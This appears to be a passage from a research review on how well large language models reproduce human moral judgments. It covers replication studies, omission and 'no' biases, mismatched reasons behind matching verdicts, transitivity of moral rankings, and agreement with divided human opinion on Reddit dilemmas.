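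Only eight of the studies could be analyzed as planned. The model reproduced the original finding in three of the eight (37.5%), while Many Labs 2 had reproduced it in four. Because there were so few studies, the 95% interval around 37.5% is wide, from about 14% to 69%.

In the other six studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model treats a matter of opinion as if it had one correct answer. In all 1,030 runs, the model answered that pushing the man off the footbridge was impermissible, whereas 17% of people in Many Labs 2 called it permissible. Giving each run a random demographic profile, such as a Black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree, did not change that answer. The six included the three studies most directly about morality (the trolley problem, a questionnaire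 on moral foundations and a study of blame and praise), so the often-quoted 37.5% provides very little information about moral psychology.

The experiment on blame and praise originated with the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In it, the chairman of a company starts a program purely for profit, knowing that it will also harm the environment or, in the other version, help it. People blame him for the harm but give him little credit for the help. Almost every run of text-davinci-003 gave him the most blame possible for the harm and the most praise possible for the help, so the model did not show the human asymmetry. When the answers were listed in reverse order, 94% of runs still gave the most blame but 96% gave no praise, which made the asymmetry very large.

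The uniformity comes partly from how a program draws its answers. If a model has two possible answers and its internal scores for them differ by $g$, it gives the favored one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

The researcher chooses the temperature $T$. With a difference of 5, the favored answer comes up 99.3% of the time at $T = 1$, the default that Park's team used, and 92.4% of the time at $T = 2$. A researcher can therefore make simulated participants disagree more or less by changing $T$, but cannot tell from the model's answers which value would match the disagreement among people.

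A small spread also inflates the usual measure of an effect. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the answers within each condition:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

If a model's averages differ by as much as people's but its answers vary one-twelfth as much, its $d$ is 12 times as large. Something similar happened with the finding that an expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat. In Many Labs 2, $d$ was 0.78, and for text-davinci-003 it was 9.25. Park's team counted this as a successful replication because the effect was in the right direction, but a researcher who used the model's result to choose a sample size would have recruited far too few people.

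### One model, eight experiments

Models other than text-davinci-003 also gave uniform answers. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70B, usually with 100 runs of each. They asked whether Knobe's chairman had intentionally harmed or helped the environment. In Knobe's study, 82% of people said the harm was intentional and 23% said the help was. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, the figures were 100% and 0%.

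The team reported both correlations and effects, so the two tests can be compared on the same material. The table covers GPT-4, which matched people best overall. The correlations are between GPT-4's average answers and people's, by condition or by question.

| Subject | Averages compared | r | The effect in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame and intention (Knobe's chairman) | Too few | None | Present and exaggerated |
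| When deception is forbidden, allowed or required | 9 | .96 | Present, but less approval of required deception |
| Whether someone broke a rule | 31 | .92 | Present: a rule's purpose matters more if it is a good one |
| Judging a risk by its outcome, one outcome shown | 12 | .84 | Present and much larger than in people |
| The same, both outcomes shown | 12 | .96 | Present for two questions, missing for four |
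| Which of two people caused an outcome | 16 | .68 | Present in one kind of case, reversed in the other |
| Whether consent is valid | 9 | .58 | Reversed |

(The eighth experiment was a questionnaire on moral foundations, on which GPT-4's average answers correlated with people's at .82.)

In the experiments on outcomes, two people take the same risk but only one causes harm. Volunteers who saw both outcomes still judged the unlucky person slightly more negligent and reckless, and thought the harm had been slightly more likely beforehand. GPT-4's ratings of the two people did not differ significantly on any of these points, and it put the probability of harm at 50% for both in all 99 valid runs. Even so, its ratings correlated with human ratings at .96, as high as any correlation in the table.

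The correlation of .96 is probably high largely because the questions used different scales, some from 0 to 100 and others from 1 to 7. The team seems to have calculated it from the raw numbers, because the people's answers had an average standard deviation of about 10, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. In that case, any respondent who used the scales as instructed would show a high correlation, since probabilities of around 50 are larger than ratings of around 4. All four models had correlations above .82 on this experiment, including Gemini Pro, which had only 27 valid answers and showed none of the six effects.

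In the consent experiment, people rated consent as at least as valid when a capable adult gave it without thinking the matter through as when she thought carefully. GPT-4 and the other models in the analysis rated the careless consent as less valid. This matches what many philosophers and lawyers say about consent, so the models' ratings may reflect the academic literature instead of public opinion, though the experiment can't establish that.

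In the causation experiment, an alarm goes off only if two people are in a room, and one of them has been ordered to stay away. People call the rule-breaker more of a cause than they would if both had permission to be there. If one person is enough to set off the alarm, people call the rule-breaker less of a cause. GPT-4 called the rule-breaker more of a cause in both cases, so its judgments, unlike people's, didn't depend on how the alarm works.

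Training-data contamination doesn't explain which experiments succeeded. GPT-4's answers closely followed people's in the deception study, even though it was still an unpublished manuscript, and exaggerated the main effect in the study of outcomes, even though it was very recent. Almeida and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure agreement separately for each narrow topic, and that proposals to replace participants with models were "clearly off the mark, at least right now".

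In a larger study published in 2025, Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the model, 73 to 81% of the main effects replicated. The rate was significantly lower for studies of socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics. This may be because these topics are harder for models or because developers train models to answer cautiously about them, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

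### Omission bias and the pull toward "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested for it in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The paper first circulated as a preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). The human participants and the models had to decide or advise what to do, whereas Fränken's volunteers judged what somebody else had done.

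In the first study, 285 people from a representative American sample and the four models answered 22 questions. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people on these. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. On these, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that this pattern held whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule. Strict respect for rules therefore can't explain it.

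The results could still have had a simpler explanation, because a respondent who tends to answer "no" will appear to dislike acting when the question is "Do you act?" The second study, with 474 people, addressed this by adding logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the method with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help.

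Let $y_1$ be the share of "yes" answers to the first question and $y_2$ the share to the second. Anyone who says yes to one should say no to the other, so for consistent respondents the two shares add up to 1. Any shortfall measures the bias toward "no", and averaging the two versions removes that bias from the estimate of how often respondents would help:

$$\text{bias toward "no"} = 1 - y_1 - y_2 \qquad\qquad \text{helping} = \frac{y_1 + (1 - y_2)}{2}$$

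Suppose a model answers "yes" to leaving 30% of the time and "yes" to staying 40% of the time. The first question alone suggests it would help in 30% of cases, and the second suggests 60%. The corrected figure is 45%, with a bias toward "no" of 30 points.

The corrected figure still doesn't isolate omission bias, since a respondent might care more about the meeting than about the roommate. Isolating it requires another pair of versions that keep the same stakes but swap which choice requires action. In one, the meeting is under way and helping means leaving it. In the other, the meeting hasn't started and helping means staying where you are. Someone who weighs only the roommate against the meeting will choose the same way in both, while someone with omission bias will help more often in the second.

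404 Media reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. This gap of nearly 50 points is the omission bias. These figures also complicate the finding that models are more altruistic than people, because the models were more altruistic only when the altruistic option required no action.

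Both biases appeared again in the third study, in which 491 people and the models answered everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Switching between opposite versions of a question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model. In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and traced both biases to post-training.

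The bias toward "no" also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether models tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, as people often do. The models leaned toward "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, turning neutral A-or-B questions into yes-or-no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%.

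Huang followed up the finding in 2026 with much newer models and separated the possible sources of the bias. In a yes-or-no question, "no" usually comes second and also expresses disagreement, so a preference for "no" could be a preference for a word, a position or a verdict. The largest biases came almost entirely from words and positions. Several of the newest models had hardly any overall bias by Cheung's kind of test, but only because separate biases canceled out. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, a bias toward one verdict remained.

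The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it had a firm preference, so a set of easy dilemmas can make a biased model look unbiased. Longer reasoning reduced the overall bias considerably in three Claude models, but in Claude Sonnet 4.6 it removed only the preference for a position, not the preference for a word.

Huang didn't test omission bias, but *OMIT the Action* (2026) does, using models from several companies and new scenarios that set five ethical positions against one another. It fairly criticizes the 2025 study for using only thirteen dilemmas, taking them from earlier research on people, and mostly opposing just two considerations, the best overall outcome and moral rules. The Reddit dilemmas partly address these criticisms, since they are closer to the questions people actually bring to chatbots.

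Fränken's team had found no clear omission effect in GPT-4 a year earlier. The two results are compatible if the bias affects what models advise more than how they judge what others have done. Nobody has tested this directly, but such a difference would matter for moral psychology, where researchers often treat "Is this permissible?" and "Would you do it?" as interchangeable.

### Can models replace participants?

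*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion et al., 2023) makes the limited proposal that models would be most useful for certain topics, tasks, samples and stages of research.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues objected the same year in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*. They argued that researchers can trust a model's answers to a new kind of scenario only after comparing them with human answers, and that once researchers have the human answers, they no longer need the model's.

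A researcher who needs item norms for 1,000 vignettes can reasonably have people rate a random 100, check the model's ratings against theirs, and use the model's ratings for the other 900. The check applies to those 900 because the 100 were drawn at random from the same pool. A correlation alone would be a poor check. This method still requires some human ratings, but far fewer than rating every vignette would.

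Experimental effects have no such pool. Experiments usually test a manipulation that nobody has tried before, and a model's success with earlier manipulations is a poor guide to the next one. In one set of studies, GPT-4 reproduced people's judgments of deception but reversed their judgments of consent. A researcher who validated it on deception and then used it to study consent would have published the opposite of what people think. The objection is therefore much stronger against simulated experiments than against simulated norms.

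Choosing a prompt also requires human data. Nie's team used an automatic search to find the wording that brought an OpenAI model's answers closest to people's on the moral stories. The best wording was "James is a consequentialist", which raised agreement from 32% to 40%. It would have been hard to identify that sentence as the best way to imitate the public without human answers for comparison.

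Some differences between models and people may be improvements. Almeida's team points out that if judging a risk by its outcome is a mistake, a model that avoids the mistake gives better judgments. That would be a good reason to consult the model about negligence, but it would also make the model a poor stand-in for jurors who make the mistake.

Defenders of a limited role reply that models can help pilot studies and generate hypotheses, where a human study follows in any case. If a model wrongly predicts an effect, the volunteers' responses will correct the error. This works well for hypotheses, because a bad one wastes only the time needed to test it. Piloting carries a less visible risk, since researchers may never test an effect on people if the model misses it.

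Park's eight studies give a small example of that risk. A researcher who pursued only the effects that text-davinci-003 reproduced would have kept three, two of which held up in Many Labs 2. She would have dropped the other five, including two that also held up. One was that calling people "consumers" lowers their trust in others to save water, and the other was that a student who hasn't prepared for class feels more likely to be called on. For the second, the model showed the opposite effect, with a $d$ of −2.49 against 0.18 in people, so its answer would have looked like strong evidence against a real effect.

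## Whether matching ratings rest on matching reasons

Two people might both rate copying a classmate's exam answers −3, one because honest students will look worse by comparison and the other because copying breaks the rules. If it were a practice exam that nobody grades, with the same rule against copying, the first person should rate the copying less harshly and the second should not. Nobody could predict this difference from their original ratings alone.

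A model's ratings can match people's while depending on different features of the vignettes, in which case the match may not carry over to new ones. To find out whether this is the case, researchers need more than the ratings. They can ask raters for their reasons, or have them rate something that often underlies a moral judgment, such as a character's motives. They can compare vignettes that differ in one feature. *MoCa* used roughly this method to estimate how much weight models give to avoidable harm. Researchers can also test whether a rater's choices are consistent with one another, or look inside open models for signals that track particular moral concerns.

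### Reasons for rejecting an excuse

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected reasons along with verdicts. In one item, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay. All the models marked it as morally wrong, which is true of the theft but has little to do with the toll.

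The team took 500 items from ETHICS, a public collection of moral scenarios, and had three people from a pool of five judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority verdict on 88 to 89% of items. When raters called an everyday act wrong, they also ticked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The team measured the overlap between two raters' choices as

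$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of principles that both raters ticked, divided by the number that at least one of them ticked. The average overlap was .35 between a person and a model, .42 between two people and .69 between two of the leading models. So a model's reasons differed from a person's only a little more than another person's did.

The differences between models and people were also systematic. For excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. Some of this difference may come from how the models understood the form. Several of them marked "I walked him yesterday" as a morally wrong excuse for not walking the dog, though it is only a weak one. The human sample is also small, and its five annotators have similar Central European backgrounds, so they may share habits that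 other people don't.

### Loyalty and care in decisions to report a crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compares reasons as well as decisions. In its scenarios, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by anyone from a stranger to a close relative. The models had to explain their answers, and in each explanation the researchers counted the words that a published dictionary links to a moral foundation. Four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios and marked the foundations that applied.

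The models' predictions of whether people report such crimes closely followed the annotators' decisions, but the reasons matched less well. The share of loyalty in the models' explanations correlated with the annotators' choices at about .7, but the share of care correlated at about −.54. Taken at face value, the negative correlation means that the models tended to mention care less where people found it more relevant.

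Word counts are weak evidence that a model's reasons match people's. The words counted in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* include "assault" and "victim" for care, "theft" and "fraud" for fairness, and "family" for loyalty. A model that only restates the scenario therefore scores on these foundations. Some of the correlation for loyalty could arise because the word "family" appears when the culprit is a relative, which is also when people are likely to tick loyalty.

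Counting words also can't distinguish a reason that decided the answer from one that was outweighed. When o3-mini predicted that people would not report a best friend's burglary, a third of its score went to authority because its explanation contained the word "illegal", even though the explanation mentioned illegality as something that friendship can outweigh. The researchers repeated their main analyses with a trained text classifier and found similar patterns, but that check covered differences among the models' answers, not the comparison with people.

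The close match also applies only to predictions of what people do. The models favored reporting more than 90% of the time on average when asked whether it was right or whether they would do it, but predicted that people would report only about half the time. The study doesn't compare the models' answers to those first two questions with human answers.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models weigh moral foundations differently from people, and that more capable models differ more. Its author calls the results preliminary, and the human baseline comes from a single sample.

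### What motives a whistleblower seems to have

Using ratings on a common scale avoids having to compare ticked boxes with counted words. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used such ratings to compare five models with two published human samples, of 125 and 742 people. In the scenario, a physician, Dr. Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr. Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Each person read one of these four versions.

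People and models then rated Dr. Bauer from 1 to 6 on 16 character traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and on four possible motives: doing one's duty, helping others, benefiting oneself and harming others. They did not rate whether the act itself was right. Each model produced 200 sets of ratings per version, each from a prompt describing a German respondent of a given age and gender.

The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with people's at .90 to .95 in the smaller sample and .75 to .94 in the larger one. But each correlation is based on only four pairs of averages, and two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers correlate at .90 or more one time in 20. A rater who only distinguished keeping quiet from speaking up would correlate with people's ratings at .84 in the smaller sample and .66 in the larger. Llama-3.1 8B had a correlation of .92 even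 though it rated Dr. Bauer's character almost the same for keeping quiet (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08). People's average ratings for these were 2.70 and 3.38.

Wu and Dreher therefore put more weight on how the ratings change when Dr. Bauer speaks up. The table shows these changes in points, averaged over the three ways of speaking up, with the smaller human sample for comparison.

| Rating | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1 8B |
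|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +2.61 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +3.93 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +3.52 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −3.07 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Harming others | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.38 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

People and models agreed that speaking up reflects well on Dr. Bauer's character and sense of duty. But every model rated a whistleblower as having a stronger desire to help than someone who kept quiet, and people did not.

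The newspaper version shows the widest gap. People rated Dr. Bauer's wish to harm others 3.68, while the models' ratings ranged from 1.32 to 2.63. People rated the wish to help 2.80, while four of the five models rated it between 4.79 and 5.16. The larger human sample gave almost the same ratings (3.74 for harming and 2.66 for helping), so the gap isn't due to the smaller sample of 125 people. Stretching or shifting the models' ratings wouldn't remove the gap either, because people and models disagree about which motives fit the act.

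Wu and Dreher also estimated how strongly each motive was associated with the character rating, with the other motives and the story version held constant. For the motive of harming others, the coefficient was −0.13 to −0.15 in people and between −0.07 and 0.01 in most of the models. The difference was significant for four models and just missed significance for Gemini 2.5 Pro (p = .051). This is weaker evidence than the table, because the models' ratings bunched near the ends of the scale, which can distort such coefficients. Raters gave all their ratings at once, so the analysis can't show that anyone inferred a motive before judging the character. The study used only one story, and models may do better or worse on acts that arouse less suspicion.

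### Choices that no ranking can explain

A rater who compares acts by how wrong they are should be able to rank them, which requires their judgments to be transitive. If they judge x worse than y and y worse than z, they must also judge x worse than z. If they instead judge z worse than x, no set of wrongness scores for the three acts can produce those judgments.

Wasson and colleagues tested this with Clifford's vignettes. They picked one violation for each of seven principles (the usual foundations, with physical and emotional care kept apart) and had five models choose the worse act in each of the 21 possible pairs. They did this at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. Because each choice was a probability, they tried three rules for how closely a model's choices had to follow a ranking.

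| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking that the model favors at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| Strict | One ranking that the model follows at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | Choices that could come from drawing one of several rankings each time | 13 of 60 |

The mixture standard is less obvious than the other two. Write $P_{xy}$ for the probability of choosing x as worse than y. Any mixture of rankings must satisfy

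$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

for every three acts, because every ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. A model that is certain about the first two pairs but evenly split on the third gives 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. It therefore fails the mixture standard, though it meets the weak one.

Meeting the weak standard in 60% of sets is far better than guessing, since random choices on 21 pairs would form a consistent ranking only 0.24% of the time (7! rankings out of 2²¹ possible patterns). GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict standard in 6.

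However, reversing the order of the two acts in each pair changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least bad for Grok 4.1 Fast, and most of the other principles also changed rank. A bias toward the act in one position could produce this. If a fixed list determines which act comes first in each pair, a model that always picks the first act makes perfectly transitive choices, and reversing the pairs reverses its ranking. Passing the test therefore does not prove that a model weighed anything, as Wasson and colleagues accept.

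When the team averaged the models' choices, the rankings for four of the five models put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. But averaging can create a ranking that was never there, as an invented example shows.

| Probability of choosing | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as worse than cheating | .90 | .40 | .65 |
| Cheating as worse than disloyalty | .90 | .40 | .65 |
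| Harm as worse than disloyalty | .40 | .90 | .65 |

In set 1, the model's judgments are circular, with harm worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than harm. Set 2 contains a different circle. The average is a consistent ranking of harm, cheating and disloyalty, so researchers who compared only the model's averages with people's would conclude that the model shares people's priorities.

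Several things limit what the failures show. The acts in each set were roughly similar in severity, so many choices were close. People's moral choices also shift with the order of presentation, although earlier research found them to be transitive under standards like these. The physical harms were somewhat worse than the disloyal acts in every set by Clifford's ratings, so the averaged ranking may reflect the severity of the particular vignettes rather than a priority among principles. Finally, the models had no chance to reason before they chose.

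### Moral foundations inside models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined internal activations, rather than outputs such as explanations and choices, in seven open base models and their seven tuned versions. The team expanded Clifford's vignettes to about 200 for each of five foundations, then calculated a direction for each foundation by subtracting average activations, as Cho's team did for a single moral direction in the value entanglement study.

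The human judgments were labels people gave to Reddit posts. If a model's care direction corresponds to what people mean by care, posts labeled as care should lie further along it than comparison posts. This pattern held for all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, but the separation was sometimes slight. The paper's lower bound is an AUC of .55, meaning that a labeled post outscores a comparison post 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best, so they somewhat overstate the separation.

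The directions for moral foundations affect models' answers. In 68 of 70 cases, when Yu and colleagues added a foundation's direction to a model's activations during a moral foundations questionnaire, the model's score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the amount added. Post-training strengthened the directions in some model families and weakened them in others.

The comparison with people is about categories. A model could separate care from loyalty as people do and still give loyalty much less weight when rating how wrong an act is. To test this, researchers would have to change a direction inside the model and check whether its vignette ratings move closer to human norms or further away.

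### The case against curated scenarios

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object to vignettes because whoever writes one has already picked out the facts that matter. The elevator item, for example, mentions that the neighbor is elderly but not the color of the carpet. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. An adviser or an autonomous agent has to notice for itself that something morally important is happening. By their count, only one of the 69 papers they surveyed gave models raw information to sort through.

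They also doubt that models should be judged by whether they match human verdicts. In 52 of the 69 papers, researchers compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, often crowd workers' answers. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so a majority verdict isn't a correct answer. They would test whether a model's verdicts stay within a reasonable range, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether it can justify its verdicts. In 33 of the papers, researchers asked models for justifications but never tested whether the verdicts depended on those justifications.

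Some direct evidence supports the first objection. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarizes two experiments from *Discerning What Matters*. On standard published vignettes, GPT-4o scored higher than non-expert people on four of five aspects of moral competence. On new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at picking out the relevant facts. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle such scenarios better.

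A later paper co-written by Lazar, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), is more optimistic. Philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover for each of several hundred dilemmas, and leading models' analyses covered only about 60 to 75% of those points. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the lists themselves. The lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points. So the models could identify most of the relevant considerations, even if they left some out when writing an analysis.

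But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either identifying considerations in a written dilemma is easy, or the automated judge counted loose matches when it compared the lists. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

The survey's argument is about moral competence, which is more than a psychologist needs from a model that rates vignettes. Short, curated descriptions are the right test material if the task is to predict how people will rate such descriptions.

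### When only the verdict matters

Defenders of the models can reply that people's reasons often don't match each other's either. The people in Machidon's study often ticked different principles for the same act. Psychologists also use the term "moral dumbfounding" for cases where someone stands by a verdict after giving up every reason they had offered for it. If people's explanations are partly afterthoughts, a model that fails to reproduce them may still capture what drives their judgments.

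Models' explanations are no more trustworthy than people's. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scores answers to dilemmas on a six-stage scale of moral development and finds that some models give arguments typical of the highest stages but choose actions typical of lower ones. Whether a person's and a model's explanations match is therefore weak evidence of whether their judgments depend on the same things.

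The reply is weaker against the whistleblowing study, because its raters were assessing a whistleblower's motives rather than explaining their own judgments. How people see those motives is worth predicting, whatever caused their verdict on his character.

Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the models are used for. Wu and Dreher accept that models may be useful for predicting some average responses. All five of their models, like people, rated Dr. Bauer's character higher for going to the compliance department or the authorities than for going to the press or keeping quiet. A hospital could have used any of them to learn which routes make the best impression. It would have learned little about why staff distrust a colleague who goes to the press, because most of the models described that colleague as eager to help and hardly hostile.

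## Scenarios on which people disagree with one another

People can condemn the same theft for different reasons, but on other scenarios their verdicts themselves differ. No single rating can then match them all, and a model's rating can be close to the human average even though few people gave that rating.

### What an average conceals

An average rating near the midpoint of a scale can result from either agreement or disagreement. If 100 people all rate an act 0 on a scale from −4 to 4, the average is 0. It is also 0 if 50 of them rate the act −4 and the other 50 rate it 4. A model that rates the act 0 matches the average in both cases, but in the second case its rating is 4 points away from every person's.

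Extreme averages can't hide this much disagreement. On this scale, the standard deviation of the ratings behind a norm $h$ can be at most

$$s_{\max} = \sqrt{(4 - h)(4 + h)}$$

On a scale from −4 to 4, the standard deviation of people's ratings can be as high as 4 when the mean rating, or norm, is 0. It can be no higher than 1.31 when the norm is −3.78, as it was when Mickelberg's volunteers rated pushing an amputee in front of a train. A set of vignettes made up mostly of extreme acts therefore leaves out the ones on which people could disagree most.

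To compare the answers themselves, researchers use response distributions. Let $P(y)$ be the share of people who give answer $y$ and $Q(y)$ the share of a model's answers. The total variation distance is

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

It is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, so it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answer in common). Normalized entropy measures how evenly one distribution is spread over the $K$ possible answers:

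$$H(P) = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{y} P(y)\log P(y)$$

It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all the answers are equally common.

Suppose that 60% of people call an act acceptable and 40% call it unacceptable, while a model answers "acceptable" 95% of the time. The total variation distance between the people's answers and the model's is ½(.35 + .35) = .35. The normalized entropy is .97 for the people and .29 for the model. The table includes two more hypothetical models.

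| Model's answers (acceptable/unacceptable) | Distance from people's 60/40 | Normalized entropy (people: .97) |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | .35 | .29 |
| 5/95 | .55 | .29 |
| 40/60 | .20 | .97 |

The first two models have the same entropy, although one favors the majority's verdict and the other the minority's. The third model has exactly the right entropy but still gets the majority's verdict wrong. Total variation distance also has a weakness on rating scales, because it ignores how far apart the answers are. If everybody rates an act 2, a model that always answers 3 and a model that always answers −4 are both at distance 1.

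A single answer from a model can leave out much of what people think when they disagree. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that in a trolley problem with three options, 26.9% of bilingual Persian and English speakers would push the man, 34% would flip the switch and 39.2% would do nothing. This is close to an even split, with a normalized entropy of .99 out of a maximum of 1. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch, which was not the most common human answer.

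### Dilemmas from an online forum

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of agreement on contested cases. The team collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, along with the direct replies, from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum from which Cheung's team adapted its everyday dilemmas. Posters describe something they did, and commenters give a verdict and explain it. Russo's team kept the replies that found the poster either at fault or not at fault, and relabeled these verdicts "unacceptable" and "acceptable".

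Models train on a lot of Reddit text, so the team took steps to limit contamination. They used GPT-4o-mini to retell each post without the forum's jargon, then prompted it three times to judge whether the retelling came from the forum. They dropped the post if any of the three answers was yes. This left only 7.2% of the posts, or 1,618 dilemmas, with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

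The consensus on a dilemma is the share of commenters who gave the majority verdict, from 50% to 100%. The team sorted the dilemmas by consensus into five bins of 323 or 324 each. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Databricks and Alibaba about every dilemma, repeating the question to each model as many times as there were human judgments of that dilemma. They measured disagreement as the difference between the share of people who called the act acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did. With two possible answers, this equals the total variation distance.

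The average distance was .23 to .25 for the three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) and .29 to .34 for the other seven. A panel drawing answers from all the models did slightly better, at .22. The models matched people well when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but the distance grew as consensus fell. In the most divided cases, it reached .34 for the OpenAI models and about .30 for the panel. If 55% of people call an act acceptable, a distance of .34 could mean the model calls it acceptable 89% of the time. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on one verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable".

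For comparison with these distances, the table shows how two very simple programs would score if the dilemmas were spread evenly within each bin. One always gives the majority's verdict, and the other splits its answers evenly on every dilemma.

| Commenters behind the majority verdict | Dilemmas | Always the majority verdict | Always an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 324 | .45 | .05 |
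| 60–70% | 324 | .35 | .15 |
| 70–80% | 324 | .25 | .25 |
| 80–90% | 323 | .15 | .35 |
| 90–100% | 323 | .05 | .45 |
| All | 1,618 | .25 | .25 |

A program that always gave the majority verdict would have an average distance of .25, about the same as the OpenAI models, and its distance would also grow as consensus fell. The pattern in the results is therefore what one would expect of a model that usually picks the more popular verdict but repeats it too often, a milder form of the "correct answer" effect that Park's team found. It doesn't mean that the models favor the less popular verdict in hard cases.

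Two separate groups of 32 commenters would differ by about .08 on average through chance alone, so a model also shouldn't be expected to reach a difference of zero. But chance accounts for very little of the OpenAI models' average difference of about .24, because it narrows a real gap about as often as it widens one.

The gap depends partly on the sampling temperature. Every distance was larger at temperature 0, where a model's answers hardly vary, than at temperature 1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from .29 to .41. The team therefore reported its main results at temperature 1. It also told the models to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender, or as one with a profile inferred from a commenter's posting history. The distances with these personas were .29 and .27, no better than those of the OpenAI models without them.

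Forum commenters choose which posts to answer and can read earlier replies first, so 32 comments are not 32 independent opinions. A consensus of 90% may partly reflect commenters following earlier replies.

Other researchers have noticed the same certainty on different questions. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports that models showed little of the indecision that people express about who should receive a scarce kidney. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* reports that models' answers varied little on whether statements that rank animals below humans are wrong, although people still argue about this. Post-training may be one cause of this uniformity. SimBench, a benchmark that compares models' answers with those of whole groups of people, is relevant to this possibility.

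### The values people and models mention

Russo's team also compared the explanations. They used a classifier to identify the values in each one, such as honesty or a brother's emotional well-being, and grouped the 3,783 resulting expressions into 60 values. An algorithm proposed the groups, which were poorly separated, and five annotators corrected them by hand.

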